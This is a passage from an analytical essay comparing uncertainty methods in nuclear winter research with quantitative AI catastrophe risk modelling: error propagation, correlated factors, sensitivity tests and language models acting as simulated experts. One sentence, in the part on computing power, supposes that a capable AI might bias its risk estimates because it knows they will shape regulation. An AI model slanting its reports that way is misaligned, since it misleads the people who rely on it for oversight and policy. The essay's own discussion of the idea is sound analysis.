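Both kinds of estimate multiply a series of factors, so the same rule for errors applies to both. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the rule for small errors. If the factors are independent, their squared relative uncertainties add up to the squared relative uncertainty of the product. For large errors, the same sum works with logarithms. If the factors could be too high or too low by multiples of k₁, k₂ and so on, the product could be off by a multiple of K, where

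(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …

This holds when the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) points out that a desk calculator can replace a Monte Carlo simulation in that case.

Take an invented estimate of cooling with five factors. The best guess for the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere is 3%, but it could be thirty times lower (0.1%) or thirty times higher (90%). The burned area, the fuel load, the soot per kilogram of fuel and the response of the climate are each uncertain by a factor of two. Then

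ln K = √(3.40² + 4 × 0.69²) ≈ 3.67, so K ≈ 39

A perfect climate model would remove one of the four twofold uncertainties and leave the total uncertain 37-fold. Removing all four would still leave it uncertain thirtyfold. Narrowing the uncertainty in the share of soot from thirtyfold to tenfold would bring the total down to about 15-fold.

A realistic estimate of the uncertainty in the climate response is a factor of two. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, the 2014 study by Mills and colleagues, gives soot an e-folding lifetime of 8.7 years (8.4 in another published account), compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier work. Faster computers have therefore mostly improved a step that was already one of the better understood.

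Some published estimates are this uncertain. *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on an online forum, splits the soot estimate into four factors, from the fuel density to the share of soot that rains out. It gives a 90% probability that the next large nuclear war would cool the Earth by between 0.004 and 4 degrees. The top of that range is 1,000 times the bottom, so each end is a factor of about 32 from the geometric midpoint.

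The AI cyber models have no comparable main source of uncertainty. Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution of total risk changes once one factor is known. No single factor explained most of the spread in any of their nine scenarios, and all the factors contributed about equally. If four factors are each uncertain fivefold, the total is uncertain 5^√4 = 25-fold, and knowing one factor exactly reduces this to 5^√3 ≈ 16-fold. Research on any one factor would therefore narrow the estimate only a little.

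That finding is about dollar losses, and a language model supplied the ranges for eight of the nine scenarios. It may not hold for catastrophes. In an estimate of deaths from an engineered epidemic, the size of the worst epidemics could easily account for most of the uncertainty, as the height the soot reaches does in estimates of nuclear winter.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the factors are independent, but many of them are linked. The National Academies note that the fuel load affects both the amount of smoke and how high it rises. If the fuel load and the share of soot reaching the stratosphere always rose and fell together, the invented estimate would be uncertain 71-fold instead of 39-fold. But a survey of the fuel would then determine both factors, so a link between factors can also make a measurement more valuable.

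Correlations between parameters are probably more common in AI risk. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume parameters are independent and rarely justify it, although the same AI system may help with several steps. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. In the example with four factors, each uncertain by fivefold, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would raise the total uncertainty from 25-fold to about 160-fold.

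The rule also fails when an effect levels off. If 150 Tg of soot already blocks about 66% of the sunlight, thirty times as much could block only the remaining third, so a thirtyfold error in the soot would change the loss of light by a factor of at most about 1.5. For a very large war, some steps therefore reduce the errors carried over from earlier ones, so the National Academies' statement that uncertainty grows with every step from the war to its effects on society is too strong.

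Thresholds, by contrast, turn a small error into a large one. A slightly more humid atmosphere can carry smoke into the stratosphere that would otherwise have stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in the explanations their language model gave for its estimates. According to its explanations for attacks on large infrastructure, current AI could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but a system able to solve every task in the benchmark probably could. A model that multiplies smoothly changing factors would miss that jump.

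### Which methods transfer

| Method | Use in nuclear winter research | Use for AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the path into steps | War, soot, smoke height, climate, food | Transfers to paths that someone can name |
| Separating source from response | Fixed amounts of soot, such as 5 Tg | Transfers, best for sudden events |
| Sensitivity tests | Varying the amount, height and make-up of smoke | Transfer, but depend on judged ranges |
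| Model intercomparison | Several models with the same inputs | Transfers, but no track record to weight the models |
| Simulation from physical law | Climate and crop models | Transfers only to physical or biological harm |

Engineers were splitting disasters into steps before anyone modelled a nuclear winter. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures and gave each one a probability. The method suits reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. Nobody can do that for an AI system with general abilities and an open-ended range of uses, so for AI the method works only for paths that someone has thought of.

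The main benefit of splitting is that it shows where people disagree. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 estimates of existential hazards. Two of these concern the chance that research on more dangerous influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both use the same simple model, which combines the chance that someone becomes infected in a laboratory with the chance that biosecurity fails. The results differ by a factor of more than 10 million. If the whole gap comes from those two factors, the estimates must differ on at least one of them by more than

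√10,000,000 ≈ 3,200

Hess identified fuel loads and smoke heights as the disputed inputs in the nuclear winter debate, and other researchers could then test them. A probability alone from each side would not have shown which inputs to test. AI modellers will often find that the disputed input is something like the number of people who would want to start an epidemic, which is much harder to test.

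Splitting also suits a single chain of events better than a web of effects. Stanford FSI's *Today’s AI Threat*, a summary of a magazine article, argues that AI resembles the "uncertain and complex cascades" of a nuclear winter more than a sudden nuclear attack. Its examples are disinformation, political polarisation and the erosion of trust. The comparison is a fair warning against all-or-nothing thinking, but it does not help to estimate the harm, because such cascades are the part of a nuclear winter that existing models handle worst. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does not claim to cover diffuse harms such as labour market disruption either.

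### Separating the source from the response

Climate modellers can simulate the effects of 5 Tg of soot without assuming who started the war. Anyone who doubts the fire simulations in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* can use a different soot input and keep the same climate model.

AI risk modellers could work the same way, and this seems the most useful method for them to borrow. They could specify a standard event, such as the release of a pathogen that spreads at a given rate or a two-week power failure across a region, and ask specialists to estimate the deaths. The specialists would not need to know anything about AI, and their estimate would still be useful when a new system came out. A separate group would estimate how much AI changes the chance of the event.

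The source and the response are easier to separate for soot, because once the war is over, the cooling has no effect on how much soot the fires produced. In a long series of cyberattacks, the response changes the source, because attackers who meet a better defence switch to another target. The method therefore suits a single sudden event better than a drawn-out conflict.

### Sensitivity tests and model comparisons

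AI modellers can vary a model's inputs as easily as climate modellers can, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends such sensitivity tests for deciding where new evidence would help most. According to the paper, quantities such as the number of attackers will probably deserve attention before probabilities, because they are not capped at 100% as probabilities are.

The test depends on accurate ranges. If experts are overconfident about the number of attackers and give too narrow a range, the test will wrongly make this number seem to hardly matter. The same can happen with soot, but a fire scientist can burn more samples and correct the range.

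Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants expected the field to need several models instead of one. They pointed to weather forecasting, where researchers average many models and give more weight to those with better records. The weighting does not transfer, since no model has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but researchers could still compare models. For example, two models might disagree widely about the expected damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and that ranking could be all a government needs to know.

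The two influenza estimates came from the same model with different inputs, so the inputs must account for the whole gap between them. To learn how a model's structure affects its estimate, two teams would have to build separate models of the same scenario and use the same numbers wherever they can. Together, the two kinds of comparison would separate disagreement about numbers from disagreement about how the harm comes about, though neither would show that a model is right.

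### Where physical simulation works

Simulation from physical law is the most successful part of nuclear winter research, but it transfers least to AI catastrophes, because no equation gives the chance that a person will attempt mass murder. Still, some of the ways AI could cause mass death involve physics or biology. If an AI system caused a nuclear war, the soot and crop models would apply unchanged. In the RAND scenario where greenhouse gases are used to heat the planet deliberately, a climate model could calculate the warming. Engineers can also calculate how a failure spreads through a power grid.

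Epidemics are probably the most important case. The simplest standard model moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, the share z that eventually catches the disease follows from

1 − z = e^(−R × z)

About 80% of people become infected if R = 2, and about 94% if R = 3. Like the loss of sunlight, this share levels off, so an error in R matters less for a very contagious disease. If R = 2 and the disease kills 1% of those infected, about 64 million people would die in a world of 8 billion.

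However, R depends on how people behave. If they cut their contacts by 40%, it falls from 2 to 1.2, and the share infected drops from 80% to 31%. The equation calculates the effect of that change but cannot predict whether people will make it. Similarly, a crop model cannot predict whether governments will export grain. An engineered pathogen could also spread or kill in ways not seen in natural outbreaks.

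An AI system is itself a calculation. Its developers know every arithmetical step, but that does not give them a theory of what it will do. Touzet and colleagues say developers have "grown" these systems from data and computing power, without a blueprint linking design to behaviour. To find out what a system does in a given situation, researchers have to run it. They can do so thousands of times, which is an advantage over nuclear winter research, where nobody can repeat the war. But a contained test reproduces the system's behaviour without the society it would harm.

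### Measured constants and expert judgements

The climate calculation uses many quantities that are the same whoever measures them, such as the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree. Some of its doubtful figures could be measured too. For example, researchers could burn asphalt to check the estimate of how much soot it produces.

AI scenario models rely mostly on expert judgement. In Murray and colleagues' study, the human experts differed greatly even in how confident they were of their own ranges. More experts would give a steadier average, but it could still be wrong if they have all read the same few reports. Scarce data also leave estimators with choices to make, and Beard and colleagues warn that a clear method does not make an estimate objective, because people can read the same historical record in very different ways.

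One way to use real data is to extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. Beard and colleagues describe estimates of this kind for deaths from biological attacks, based on a power law, in which the frequency of events falls steadily as their size increases. Suppose that attacks killing at least 10 people happen once a year. The yearly rate of attacks killing at least 10 million is then

(10,000,000 ÷ 10)^(−a)

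where a describes how quickly large events become rare. With a = 0.5 the rate is 1 in 1,000, and with a = 1 it is 1 in a million. A few dozen small attacks would not determine a well enough to choose between such different answers. AI could also change a, for instance by making large attacks easier without making small ones more common.

Nuclear winter research also depends on unmeasured quantities, above all the fuel load of cities. Surveyors could measure that fuel next year if someone paid them, but no survey could show how many people would misuse an AI system that does not exist yet.

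### A fixed system and a changing one

Soot absorbs sunlight the same way it did in 1983, so a correction to a climate model stays valid. Researchers could therefore run a modern model with the 150 Tg of soot from the first Soviet simulation and learn something about the original result. Arsenals and cities do change, but usually over years.

AI systems change within months, and the people who attack and defend with them adapt. Jackson and colleagues point out that a single cyberattack can last for weeks, with each side reacting to the other, while most risk models show one likely attack against a fixed defence. As an alternative, they mention agent-based models, which simulate many actors responding to one another. These models resemble climate models in form because they also proceed step by step, but the modeller has to invent the actors' rules, whereas a climate model uses the conservation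 of energy.

The rule for combining errors shows how fast a good measurement can lose its value. Suppose that trials establish AI's effect on one step of an attack to within a factor of 1.5, and that each new generation of AI adds an independent twofold doubt. After three generations,

ln K = √(0.41² + 3 × 0.69²) ≈ 1.27, so K ≈ 3.6

The trial's results remain correct for the system it tested, but few attackers would still use that system. AI risk modelling therefore needs a budget for repeated measurements, and the workshop participants worried that the field is already short of resources.

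### Two roles for computing power

In climate work, more computing power produces more accurate solutions to equations that scientists already trust. Robock and colleagues recall that the fastest supercomputers of the 1980s were orders of magnitude slower than today's smartphones, so the early models left out much of the physics.

In AI risk, computing power mainly lets researchers sample judgements faster. Taking a hundred times as many random draws makes the calculated average ten times as precise, but it is still an average of the same judgements. Language models can now supply judgements too. An earlier study prompted a model to answer as 50 different experts, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* used only five, all cybersecurity specialists, because 50 would have taken too much time and computing.

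Its researchers tested these simulated experts. The estimated uplift rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task, and the estimates changed sensibly when the researchers described a stronger attacker or a better defence. Estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the estimates are consistent, but the evidence that they are accurate is weaker, because they agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts.

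Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since it uses AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. Unlike a climate model, a more capable AI system might bias its answers because it recognises that they will influence how people regulate AI. This is a good reason to check such estimates against human ones, but not to abandon them.

Developers also use computing power to make AI systems more capable, which has no real counterpart in nuclear winter research. Climate modellers use faster computers to model the same cloud of soot more accurately, while AI developers use them to build new systems whose risks nobody has estimated. Although weapons designers use supercomputers too, a faster computer at a climate laboratory does not add warheads to an arsenal. With AI, a growing supply of computing power could increase uncertainty faster than it helps anyone reduce it.

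### Do nuclear estimates depend on people just as much?

This comparison arguably understates the uncertainty in nuclear winter research, because people decide whether to start a war, which cities to attack and who gets food afterwards. The National Academies write that human behaviour dominates the uncertainty at both ends of the causal chain.

The objection is right about the total risk. Suppose the chance of war and the human response to famine are each uncertain by a factor of 10, the climate calculation is uncertain by a factor of 2, and everything else is known. The total is then uncertain by a factor of 28, and a perfect climate model would reduce that only to 26. Estimates of the chance of war are no better founded than those for AI. Beard and colleagues describe one that multiplies the probabilities of four events leading from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis to a nuclear war,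 and they note that its author openly selected evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist".

The objection also holds for deaths from a small war, because the estimate of 255 million deaths from 5 Tg of soot depends on the assumption that trade stops.

After a large war that produced 150 Tg of soot, no decision about trade or rationing could feed everyone unless people produced large amounts of new kinds of food. The physics in the middle of the causal chain limits what people's choices at the end can achieve. Because that middle part is physics, readers can also change the human assumptions and keep the rest of the calculation.

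Most AI scenarios lack a middle stage governed by physical laws, like the one in nuclear winter. In a cyberattack, people or AI systems make choices at every step, and no conservation law limits the damage. An engineered epidemic is closer to the nuclear case, because biology limits how fast a disease can spread and how many people it can kill. The contrast is therefore greatest between a large nuclear war and a cyberattack, and much smaller between a regional nuclear war and an epidemic.

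### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a catastrophe can change the outcome by leading people to prevent it. Robock and colleagues write that nuclear winter theory helped to end the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and they cite the leaders of both countries. In an interview in February 1985, Ronald Reagan said that reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war would "wipe out the earth as we know it". Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview published in 2000 that knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". The two countries took their first steps towards smaller arsenals in 1986, and the number of weapons in the world has since fallen by a factor of more than six.

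US intelligence agencies had expected no such effect. The CIA's secret assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (December 1984) concluded that the research was unlikely to lead directly to major cuts in the Soviet arsenal. It reported that Soviet scientists admitted large uncertainties in private while officials called the effects certain in public. It also reported that the main purpose of the Soviet work was to turn Western opinion against new American weapons.

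Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The assessment was a forecast from before Gorbachev took power, and it included the caveat that the private views of Soviet leaders were unknown. Gorbachev was looking back after more than a decade, and a politician may prefer to remember acting out of conscience. Reagan's remark proves that he knew of the theory, but not that it changed his policy. Robock and colleagues argue that the collapse of the Soviet Union cannot explain the end of the arms race because the collapse came later, in 1991. That rules out only one rival explanation, since the cost of the weapons and better relations between the two governments could have produced the same cuts.

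According to the CIA assessment, if Soviet leaders took nuclear winter seriously, civil defence officials might have to plan for about a year of survival, and a large increase in food stockpiles could be an early sign of that concern. Such changes would be much stronger evidence than quotations. On what is known, the theory probably added to the reasons for disarmament, but nobody can say how much.

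Robock and colleagues go further and write that widespread awareness of nuclear winter has so far kept nuclear powers from using their weapons. This is much harder to believe, since hardly anyone had heard of the idea between 1945 and 1983, and no country used a nuclear weapon in war then either. The research's influence on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is better documented. Researchers presented their results at three intergovernmental conferences before the negotiations and again during them, and 122 countries voted for the treaty, though none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

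Forecasts of AI catastrophe could have a similar effect, which would make them even harder to check. Suppose a correct forecast of 20% leads governments to adopt safeguards that lower the chance to 2%. The catastrophe then probably doesn't happen, and the forecaster looks like an alarmist. Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people continue to reduce each risk about as much as they do now. For AI, it is better to give two estimates, one with stated safeguards and one without, as the Delphi experts did when they put the same danger at 21.5% and 12%.

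A warning can also make matters worse. The intelligence assessment suggested that worry about nuclear winter might lead Soviet planners to emphasize biological weapons more, including genetically engineered ones. A detailed AI risk model is more directly dangerous, because a list of the steps where AI would help an attacker most is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Climate modellers can publish everything they know about soot without changing its effects, but AI risk modellers may have to withhold some details that other researchers would need to check their work.
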